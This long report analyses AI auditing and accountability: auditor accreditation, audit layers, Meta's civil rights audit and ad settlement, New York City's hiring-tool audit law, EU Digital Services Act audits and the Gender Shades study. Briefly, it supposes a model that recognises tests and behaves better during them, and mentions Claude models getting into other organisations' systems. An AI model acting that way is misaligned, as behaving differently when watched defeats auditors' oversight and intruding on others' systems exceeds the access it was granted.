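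The accounting firm Sensiba announced in November that it had become a "fully accredited assessor" for AIUC-1 (Sensiba, 2026). Buyers should ask who granted the accreditation, because accreditors' incentives differ. A national accreditation body oversees many competing schemes and loses little if one fails. If the company behind a standard picks the assessors, it wants them to be good enough to protect the standard's reputation, but also numerous and agreeable enough for the standard to sell. AIUC's insurance business could give it a reason to prefer strict assessors.

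### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many co-authors include two AIUC employees, proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The proposed body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

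The PCAOB focuses on finished work more than an ordinary accreditor does. Its inspectors choose particular audits, often the riskiest, and check whether the evidence in the files supported the auditor's opinion. An inspector of AI audits might find that an auditor had reported "no findings" about a model after testing a different version. This kind of inspection comes much closer than ordinary accreditation to checking whether the audit was right, although the inspector still relies on files that the auditor compiled.

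An overseer would need good records, and existing laws differ on what auditors can keep. California will require registered auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, so an auditor may leave with only a conclusion, which no overseer could check later. The developer could instead keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor saw, deposit a hash of it with an outside party, and open the copy for an inspector.

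### One standard or one for each industry

Percy and colleagues want accreditation, by which they mean schemes that approve companies, to develop industry by industry. Outside experts would first review narrow subjects for a company's management over several years. Because the same experts would work for many companies, they could build industry benchmarks for an accreditation scheme to use. Regulators could later make the most effective practices compulsory.

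Percy and colleagues contrast this with Facebook's civil rights audit of 2018 to 2020, which covered subjects from advertising to elections and did not compare Facebook with other companies. Civil society groups mostly responded badly, and they think one reason may be that Facebook invited outside scrutiny before it had examined itself.

The best argument for separate schemes is that only an industry can define what counts as a good result. A gambling standard could set the largest acceptable gap between the detection rates for men and women at risk, while a hospital standard would need limits on missed tumours. A standard that covers both industries, such as ISO/IEC 42001, can require little more than that a company set a limit and keep to it.

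A common standard has practical advantages, though. If one supplier sells the same model to a bank, a hospital and a casino, three industry schemes could send three teams to read the same training records. Scarce auditors would have to learn several sets of rules, and companies that work in more than one industry could choose the easiest. An industry might also have too much influence over its own standard. SB 813 leans towards a common approach by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable.

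Percy and colleagues' own examples support combining general and industry-specific standards. They describe Investors in People and Fairtrade as proven approaches, but give no results for either. Investors in People assesses employers in any industry, while Fairtrade has general standards for producers and further ones for products such as coffee and bananas. AI could similarly have common rules for management, record-keeping and auditors' independence, and industry rules for the outcomes that matter. In the casino example, the supplier would then have one audit of its training records, and the casino would have a separate audit of how well the model detects gamblers at risk.

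### Acting before the methods are ready

A standard can do harm if it makes a poor test official. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure are still notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to AB 1405 at a 2025 hearing, calling a register of auditors premature without objective standards (Citizen Portal, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony*, 2025).

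The objection is much stronger against official test methods than against a register. Legislators can already forbid auditors from examining their own work and require reports to mention that a developer refused access, because neither rule depends on better AI science. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the wider dilemma that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late leaves people exposed. For test methods, a reasonable compromise is to approve them for a year or two at a time, so that a benchmark every model has learned to pass does not remain compulsory.

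Rubber-stamping is a danger even with good standards. Companies choose their certifiers, certifiers pay their accreditors, and at each step the paying party would usually prefer a quick approval. Outsiders can spot the signs if the authorities publish a few numbers. A certifier that has audited 200 companies without refusing or suspending a certificate either has unusually good clients or is not checking them carefully. Falling audit times and identical wording in reports on very different companies are also reasons to send an inspector. The same reasoning applies to an accreditor that has never suspended a certifier.

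Too few people can audit AI systems. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, and assurance professionals know how to judge controls and evidence, but neither background is enough for every part of an audit. Accreditation would be worthless if its entry requirements were lax, but strict requirements would exclude nearly everyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests tiered certification with endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could qualify to audit security before it qualified to judge biological risks. Firms could also form consortia. The accreditation body would have to recruit its own assessors from the same small group of experts.

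The timing of audit deadlines makes the shortage worse. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. California's criteria for IVOs are due that same day, and its register opens a year later. Companies that hire an auditor in 2027 will mostly have to check its competence themselves. They could start by asking which faults it found, and which it missed, in a system whose faults were already known.

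## Making the layers work together

Competent auditors can find a fault that nobody then fixes, because many people have to accept a finding before it changes anything. For example, Playtech found a gender gap of 7.2 points at Operator 2, well over the team's two-point tolerance.

### Following one finding

The table takes that gap through every stage. Playtech's team measured it, tested a correction and published the results. The other steps are illustrative.

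| Step | What should happen | How the finding can get lost | What would show the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | The company turns "avoid unfair biases" into a two-point limit | Nobody lists gender as something to check | The list of bias categories, with reasons for omissions |
| Control | Data scientists compare detection rates every quarter | They skip a quarter | A calendar of due checks beside the signed results |
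| Decision record | The owner records the gap and chooses a response | The owner raises the limit to eight points | The dated history of the limit |
| Internal finding | Internal auditors report the breach to the board | A manager persuades them to call it an "observation" | Earlier drafts of their report |
| Correction | The team redesigns the model and the operator installs it | The redesign never goes live | The version number running at the operator |
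| External check | An outside auditor repeats the comparison on live data | The contract covers only the supplier's test version | The scope clause |
| Publication | The report gives the gap before and after the correction | The company announces a 44% improvement and omits the remaining gap | The full report beside the summary |
| Forum | A regulator or board demands a further fix | Nobody with any power reads the report | Minutes that record no decision |

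Correction is especially weak in this case. Percy and colleagues explain that Playtech typically builds models for other companies to install, so Playtech can improve the model, but the operator has to install the improved version. They report that the redesign narrowed the gap to 4.0 points in testing, but not whether Operator 2 adopted it. They also don't name the operator, so a man who gambles there can't find out that the model was more likely to miss him.

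A company can track findings in a register that lists each one's number, owner, deadline and the evidence needed to close it. External auditors should get the whole register, including closed findings, and repeat the original test for a few of the closed ones. Operator 2's gap is still 4.0 points after the redesign, which exceeds the limit on the stricter reading, so the finding should stay open until a named person accepts the remaining gap.

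Without a register, even the chief executive may not know what happened to a recommendation. Meta's cross-check programme gives certain accounts special review. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, recommended changes to the programme. According to *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026), the list covered 13,500 US accounts in 2020. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he had not seen the list and was not sure whether Meta had adopted the board's fixes.

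### Why layers do not simply add up

Suppose a company has three layers of checking and each catches 60% of defects, independently of the others. These are illustrative figures, not measurements. The share of defects that escapes all three is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%

Now suppose that 20% of defects never enter the company's records, and that all three layers rely on those records. The layers miss all of that 20%, plus 6.4% of the rest:

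0.2 + 0.8 × 0.064 ≈ 0.251, or about 25%

| Arrangement | Defects that escape |
|---|---|
| Three layers, every defect in the records | 6.4% |
| Three layers, 20% of defects missing from the records | 25.1% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that reads the records and catches 60% | 22.0% |
| The same three layers, plus an outside channel that catches 30% of all defects | 17.6% |

The outside channel is half as good at catching defects as the fourth layer, but it reduces escapes by more than twice as much. If every layer relies on the same records, at least 20% of defects will escape, no matter how many layers the company adds.

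Layers can miss the same defects even when the records are complete. If half the defects are easy to find and each of three layers catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each layer catches 30%, then each layer catches 60% overall. But about 17% of defects escape all three layers, and nearly all of those are hard ones. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them might be a hard case for both internal and external auditors.

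Meta's housing advertisements show how much a reviewer can miss by depending on the company's records. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms discriminated when choosing which users saw housing ads. In a settlement reached within days, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, and an outside firm, Guidehouse, was to verify that the system met numerical targets. Guidehouse discloses in its report that Meta proposed it for the job and the department consented.

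Variance is roughly the share of an ad's showings that Meta would have to move between groups to match the audience eligible to see it. If men are 50% of the eligible audience but get 40% of the showings, the variance is 10%. Among ads shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of ads by gender and 81.0% by estimated race.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Guidehouse checked this. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse the number of times each ad was shown to each group, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance. Recalculating would catch an arithmetic error but probably not an error in Meta's counts, because Guidehouse had no privileged access to Meta's data and ran no test ads. The settlement seems to have allowed a deeper check, since the US Department of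 Justice announced that Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance.

Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying pairs of identical ads, one with the system applied and one without. The system reduced variance, but its ads reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. Guidehouse could not have found either effect because it received no cost data and its figures counted the number of times ads were shown rather than the number of people who saw them.

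The targets were also flawed. Suppose 600 men and 400 women each see an ad once, and the target is an equal split. Meta could meet this target by showing the ad again to 200 of the same women, without reaching anyone new. Mökander and colleagues point out that most serious errors in automated systems come from flawed requirements, not coding mistakes. An auditor who checks only whether a company met its target will miss such errors. Splitting an ad's budget between groups would have been a better way to meet the settlement's goals. Imana and colleagues found that it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

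### Evidence that the company does not control

Some evidence therefore has to come from outside the company's records. Percy and colleagues note that whistleblowers and investigative journalists can expose fraud when internal checks fail or when the people committing the fraud control those checks. Nearly six years before the 2022 settlement, the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. Its reporters and other researchers kept finding problems while Facebook was promising to fix them.

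A whistleblower can report what nobody wrote down, such as an objection a colleague made by phone. Staff need a way to reach the board or a regulator without going through their managers, who may be responsible for the problem.

Incident reports are less independent when the company writes them, since it can report only what it noticed. Reports from affected people or organisations don't depend on what the company noticed. For example, when Claude models got into other organisations' systems, those organisations may have had logs that Anthropic did not control.

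Complaints to an ombudsman are likewise more independent than complaints to the bank. But people can't complain about harm they don't know about, such as never being shown a housing ad. Outside testers can find this kind of harm if the company doesn't block them. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) reports that Facebook, in settling earlier discrimination lawsuits, agreed to let the groups that had sued it test its ad platform.

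External auditors can also use these channels to estimate how much is missing from a company's records. An auditor could take 50 complaints upheld by an ombudsman and look for each problem in the bank's files. If ten are missing, perhaps 20% of problems never reach the files. This estimate is rough because people who complain are not a random sample of those harmed, but a gap that large would be a good reason to rely less on the files and do more testing.

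### What happened at Facebook

Percy and colleagues cite Facebook's civil rights audit as a case where outside scrutiny came before internal audit and backfired. They think audits of this kind served to placate outsiders rather than help managers. The audit covered too much at once, and when only one company reveals its faults, it suffers more than rivals that reveal nothing. They also note that external financial audits are more valuable when a company has first done thorough internal audits.

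Laura Murphy, a civil rights leader, led the audit from May 2018 to July 2020 with the lawyer Megan Cacace. They credited Facebook with stopping advertisers from targeting US housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or zip code, and with expanding its rules against voter suppression. But they called its approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal".

Murphy and Cacace's findings on AI partly support Percy and colleagues, because Facebook had few finished controls to audit. Its tool for checking whether a model was equally accurate for different groups was optional, and some teams had no access to it. It had also agreed to add civil rights questions to its product reviews, but all except one of those reviews were voluntary. Murphy and Cacace wanted mandatory reviews, and reviewers outside the product teams who could pause a launch.

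It was also more a broad review than an audit in the strict sense. Murphy and Cacace helped write the screening questions, pressed Facebook to change its policies, and agreed to continue as consultants, so in a later audit they would have been examining their own advice.

However, the audit's timing doesn't explain much of the anger. Civil rights groups were furious that Facebook had exempted politicians from fact-checking and left up three posts by President Trump in May 2020, and some organised an advertising boycott. Murphy and Cacace thought the posts clearly broke Facebook's own rules. Facebook's top executives had decided to leave the posts up, and an earlier internal audit would probably not have changed their minds.

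Facebook undertook the audit after civil rights groups and members of Congress asked for it. When Murphy started, the company had made no commitment to publish anything and top management was not actively involved. Both changed under pressure from advocates. This supports the opposite view, that companies build internal controls because outsiders push them to.

In a progress report, Meta (2021) described its new civil rights team as a result of the audit. The team counted 117 recommendations and actions, and reported that Meta had implemented 65, was working on 42, was evaluating eight and had rejected two. The total includes steps that Facebook was already taking, so it overstates how much the audit changed. It also gives hiring a vice president the same weight as releasing a document.

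The unfinished items were among the most important for AI. Meta listed mandatory procedures for finding bias in models, and mandatory training for the people who build them, as "Under Evaluation". It listed mandatory civil rights screening of all products as in progress, but disclosed in a footnote that it hadn't decided whether to make the screening mandatory.

The team was also small, with nine people in a company of nearly 70,000, according to Axios' *Meta's civil rights chief aims to "turn the knob" for good* (2022). In *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021), The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an umbrella group of civil rights organisations, warned that "an audit alone does not fix problems" and asked Meta to give the team enough power and resources.

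Some of the gains did not last. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta had disbanded the Responsible Innovation team that Murphy and Cacace had called a positive development. In *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023), the head of the civil rights team listed staff training and fairer ad technology among its achievements, though the ad technology was presumably the system that the settlement required. He left in January 2025 (Axios, 2025). That April, the Legal Defense Fund quit Meta's outside civil rights advisory group, complaining that Meta had not consulted the group before changing its diversity and moderation policies (*Meta slammed over DEI and moderation cuts*, Capacity, 2025).

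Outside pressure got Facebook to create a civil rights team and publish the findings, but it did not ensure that the company, now Meta, would keep what it had built. We can't tell from this one case what would have happened if Facebook had started with an internal audit.

### Which layer to build first

A company should start keeping decision records immediately, because it can't create genuine ones later. It also needs a way to receive complaints from the start. A quarterly control has to run for perhaps a year before auditors have enough results to judge whether staff carry it out reliably. The company can do its first internal audit during that year.

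The company should set and publish a date for the external audit at the start. Otherwise, managers can keep postponing it by saying they aren't ready. At AstraZeneca, managers made many of their changes because they knew an audit was coming. Percy and colleagues are probably right that early audits should be narrow, so the bank could begin with blocked payments and leave its other systems until later. But if people are already using a system that could seriously harm them, outside testing should not wait for the internal audit.

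Accreditation comes last, because assessors need finished audits to examine.

A law could help honest companies, which suffer when they alone disclose their faults. Baik and Sridharan (2022) argue for one in *Big Tech Civil Rights Audits Should Be Mandated By Law*. If every large platform had to publish a civil rights audit, readers could compare them, and a company would gain less by staying silent.

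### Matching the layers to the risk

Most AI systems don't need all four layers. Percy and colleagues recommend using fewer accountability mechanisms where the risk is lower and keeping others ready in case it increases. The choices below are one reasonable way for a bank to do this.

| System | Records | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that suggests meeting times | An owner and a line in the inventory | Only after complaints | None |
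| Chatbot that answers questions about accounts | Full records for releases and new data sources | Yearly, and after incidents | A narrow test for leaks of customers' details |
| Model that decides who gets a loan | Full records for every important choice | Yearly, and before major releases | Regular, by an accredited auditor if possible |

The risk depends mainly on what people use the system for. *Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024), by the policy centre CIPL, describes interviews with 20 organisations, including Google, Mastercard and Meta, which assess particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. CIPL chose organisations it thought were committed to responsible AI, and they described their own practices, so the interviews don't show that the approach works. But assessing each use makes sense, because the same language model could write a lunch menu or advise a doctor.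 A bank would need to reclassify its meeting tool if managers started using it to judge which staff were hardest to reach.

Audits are a much heavier burden for small firms. AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 hours, which is under 0.002% of a year's work for its 76,000 employees but would be about 11% for a firm of ten. A small firm's audit would be shorter, but not in proportion to the firm's size, because an auditor needs time to understand a complicated model whoever owns it.

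Exempting all small firms would be a mistake, since a company with five employees can sell a diagnostic model to a hundred hospitals. A better way to reduce the cost is to avoid repeating work. If the hospitals accept one audit of the model, each needs to check only how its own staff use it. Small firms in the same industry could also hire an auditor together.

Too much procedure can make even a high-risk system less safe. If the bank demands rejected options and a statement of dissent whenever somebody changes the colour of a button, staff will learn to paste in old answers, and may do the same when they release a fraud model. Percy and colleagues think a culture of openness can counteract this box-ticking. The bank could also check once a year which parts of the form had prompted a question or changed a decision, and drop the rest.

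### Who can make the company change

Mökander and colleagues note that audits can provide useful information but don't determine how decision-makers should act on it. Someone at each layer therefore needs the power to impose consequences, which Bovens considers essential to accountability.

| Layer | Forum | What it can do | When it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision documentation | The owner's manager | Reverse the decision or delay the release | The manager never reads the records |
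| Internal audit | The board | Stop the system or dismiss an executive | The chief executive controls the board |
| External audit | A regulator, court or major customer | Fine the company, order a change or cancel a contract | The report is private, or no rule covers the finding |
| Accreditation | The accreditation body | Suspend the auditor | It has no power over the company that the auditor examined |

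A bank could have all four layers and still lack an effective forum, meaning someone who can make it act on the findings. Suppose its staff record that the fraud model blocks too many customers over 80, its internal auditors report this to the board, and an accredited external auditor confirms and publishes it. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the board notes the report and leaves the model unchanged. No regulation limits the gap in blocking rates between age groups, and customers can't tell whether another bank would treat them better.

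Facebook's civil rights audit had much the same weakness. As PBS reported, its recommendations were not binding and no formal system held Facebook to them. Murphy and Cacace warned in 2020 that Facebook was taking too long to deal with possible discrimination in how it delivered ads. The US housing department, which had more power than the auditors, had already charged Facebook with discrimination over the same issue in March 2019, and that case led to the 2022 settlement.

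According to the US Department of Justice, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed. This was trivial for such a large company. More importantly, Meta had to stop using one of its advertising tools for housing ads and build the new system, with court oversight until June 2026. But the court could enforce only what the parties had agreed, including targets that Meta could meet without reaching more people.

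Courts can also punish companies for misleading the public about outside scrutiny. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The subjects included its outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. The jury counted 43.9 million violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000, for a theoretical maximum of $219.5 billion, but a judge will decide the amount (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses New Mexico Facebook trial as jury finds 43.9 million violations*). The statements dated from 2010 to 2021, so the verdict came about five years after the last of them.

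A company can act faster on a bad audit result if it chooses the consequence before the audit begins. For example, the bank could require its fraud team to restore the previous version of the model if the age gap exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row, unless the board publishes within 30 days a reason for keeping the current version.

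## Results so far in AI

New York City requires audits but attaches no consequence to a bad result. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page by NYC DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates.

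The auditor has to be independent of the employer and must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one:

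- **Men:** 0.5 / 0.5 = 1
- **Women:** 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if the tool had advanced one fewer of them.

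Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no minimum for it, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law. But other laws still ban discrimination in hiring, and a rejected applicant could use the published ratio in a lawsuit. An employer with a bad result therefore has a good reason to keep it private.

### What 391 employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for these audits in October and November 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes searching for each employer's audit report and notice to candidates.

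| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. When the students found nothing, the employer might have had no such tool, decided that its tool was exempt, or kept an audit private.

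Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders can count the employers that comply with a law but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were presumably right, but outsiders could not verify their answers.

The study has other limits. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, and the city had been enforcing the law for only about four months. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers emailed to applicants. They also missed two audit reports that employers later supplied, which suggests real job seekers would miss some too.

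Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't match its count. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search.

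The auditors based their estimate on impressions of their own clients, so it is rough. But they had no obvious reason to invent clients who hid bad results, and selective publication is the most plausible explanation for the difference.

Interviewees also described how hard the work could be. The law puts its duties on employers, but the data often belongs to the vendor that supplied the tool, and some vendors were reluctant to share it. One auditor pointed out that the city's guidance on sampling was so limited that a dishonest auditor could choose the rows with the best results. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

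### Auditing the audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

This seems to contradict the earlier figure of 2.3%, but the two studies counted different things. The reports that Wright and colleagues analysed had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the share of reports with at least one low ratio would be:

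1 − (1 − 0.023)³⁰ ≈ 0.50, or 50%

Low ratios can therefore be rare even when many audits contain one. Neither figure measures how many tools discriminate, because a ratio for a small group can fall below 0.8 by chance. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women as a whole.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor had to leave out some applicants because their race or sex was unknown. Suppose that, in the example with 100 men and 100 women, another 20 people applied without giving their sex, and all 20 were women. The published impact ratio would still be 0.8, because the audit would leave them out. If the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 40/120, or 0.33, and the true ratio would be 0.67. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 60/120, or 0.5,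 and the ratio would be 1.

Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, but this makes the extreme assumption that every missing applicant belongs to whichever group is being examined. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. This is still high enough that a published ratio slightly above 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool is fair.

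The law also lets auditors pool data from different employers and jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's own example seems to merge all the data, which blurs the distinctions between positions. An invented case shows how much this could hide:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering job | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 (women) |
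| Marketing job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 (men) |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for each job, but the audit pools the two jobs and shows perfect equality, so a woman applying for the engineering job would learn nothing useful from it.

Some audits were poor. When an employer has too little data from real applicants, the law allows the auditor to use test data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores do not measure how the tool treats anyone. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

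Two of the six people who wrote *Auditing the Audits* work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. But the paper's data and code are public, so critics can check the results.

It is hard to tell whether any hiring tool became fairer. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, and most didn't include a version number, so a better ratio could reflect a better tool or just a different set of applicants. There is some evidence that the law led employers to use the tools less. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using them, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helps applicants, because nobody audits the human recruiters who took over.

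### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, so the State Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline and tried to file complaints. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

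The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the published audits of 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential problems, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the methods. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These 32 companies had all published an audit, so they had done more to comply than most employers. The comparison therefore shows how superficial the department's checks were, but not how many employers in the city break the law. The 17 problems are only potential violations, and several may have been found at the same company.

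The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to find out why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, arguing that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This argument is unconvincing because the department rarely looked for violations and did not receive most of the test complaints.

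Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carried out the audits behind about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the firm would gain from stricter enforcement. Timko and Schmidt's account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

The city has since given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described a tougher approach under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, which includes a new analytics division and targets algorithmic decision-making, among other things. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, so employers might take the law more seriously if they expected to be fined. But a fine for failing to publish an audit would not require an employer to fix a biased tool.

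### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors a broader job and their findings more force. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must hire an independent auditor to assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether they comply with all their duties under the act, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains.

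Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text of the act in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The company then has a month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so. The reports go to the European Commission, which is a much stronger forum, in Bovens's terms, than a New York job seeker reading published audit results, because it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act.

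In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. They focused on rules about recommender systems, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive personal data in advertising. They found that auditors used inconsistent methods to assess the same requirements and examined AI systems with little technical depth.

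The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard that draws on methods from financial auditing. They could inspect documents and code, watch a procedure, question staff, get confirmation from third parties, or repeat a procedure themselves. These methods work well for processes such as approvals, which will probably keep working the same way unless somebody changes them. They are less suitable for a recommender system, whose behaviour depends on what its users do.

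An auditor checking compliance with the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling could read the platform's policy, inspect the relevant setting and interview an engineer, and find nothing wrong. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also simulate users and observe how the platform responds. For example, an auditor might create several accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds, have half of them watch football videos and half watch make-up videos, and compare the advertisements they receive. If the football accounts repeatedly got more advertisements for boots, the auditor would have reason to suspect profiling, even if the platform's policy prohibited it.

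Testing like this matters because a platform's account of its own system can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok, which tells users why it recommended a video. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be judging the platform by its own incorrect account. Other researchers found that some audit firms depended heavily on data the platforms reported about themselves.

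The act's wording also makes the audits hard to compare. It requires platforms to explain the "most significant" criteria behind their recommendations in "plain and intelligible language", but defines neither phrase. The Commission's rules require auditors' evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no thresholds. Auditors can therefore adapt to very different platforms, but two firms might reach opposite opinions on the same evidence.

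*Beyond the Checkbox* is limited to four services from three companies and a few of the act's requirements. Solarova and colleagues worked from the published reports, so an auditor who tested thoroughly but described the tests briefly would look worse than they deserved. The researchers also advocate a particular alternative, which they illustrate with only one use case. Their criticism of the auditors' methods is still persuasive, because readers have little reason to trust an audit opinion when the published report doesn't describe the tests behind it.

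In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Digital Services Act over its paid blue check marks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, nearly a year before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits did not start it.

### Audits that companies did not ask for

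The clearest evidence that an audit can improve an AI system comes from researchers who had no contract with the companies they audited. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from three companies that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Using 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, they found that the software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They published the companies' names.

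Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the error rates for women with darker skin.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
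| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for this group fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. The two unnamed companies performed worse than all three. Raji and Buolamwini argued that public naming pushed the companies to act, and the speed of the changes makes this plausible.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in the first round, so they might also have been improving, from a worse start. The named companies knew which photographs the researchers had used and could have tuned their software to do well on similar ones. The improvement was also limited to one narrow task, guessing gender. A system that does this accurately can still misidentify people or help police watch a protest, so the audit could not show whether anyone should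 use it.

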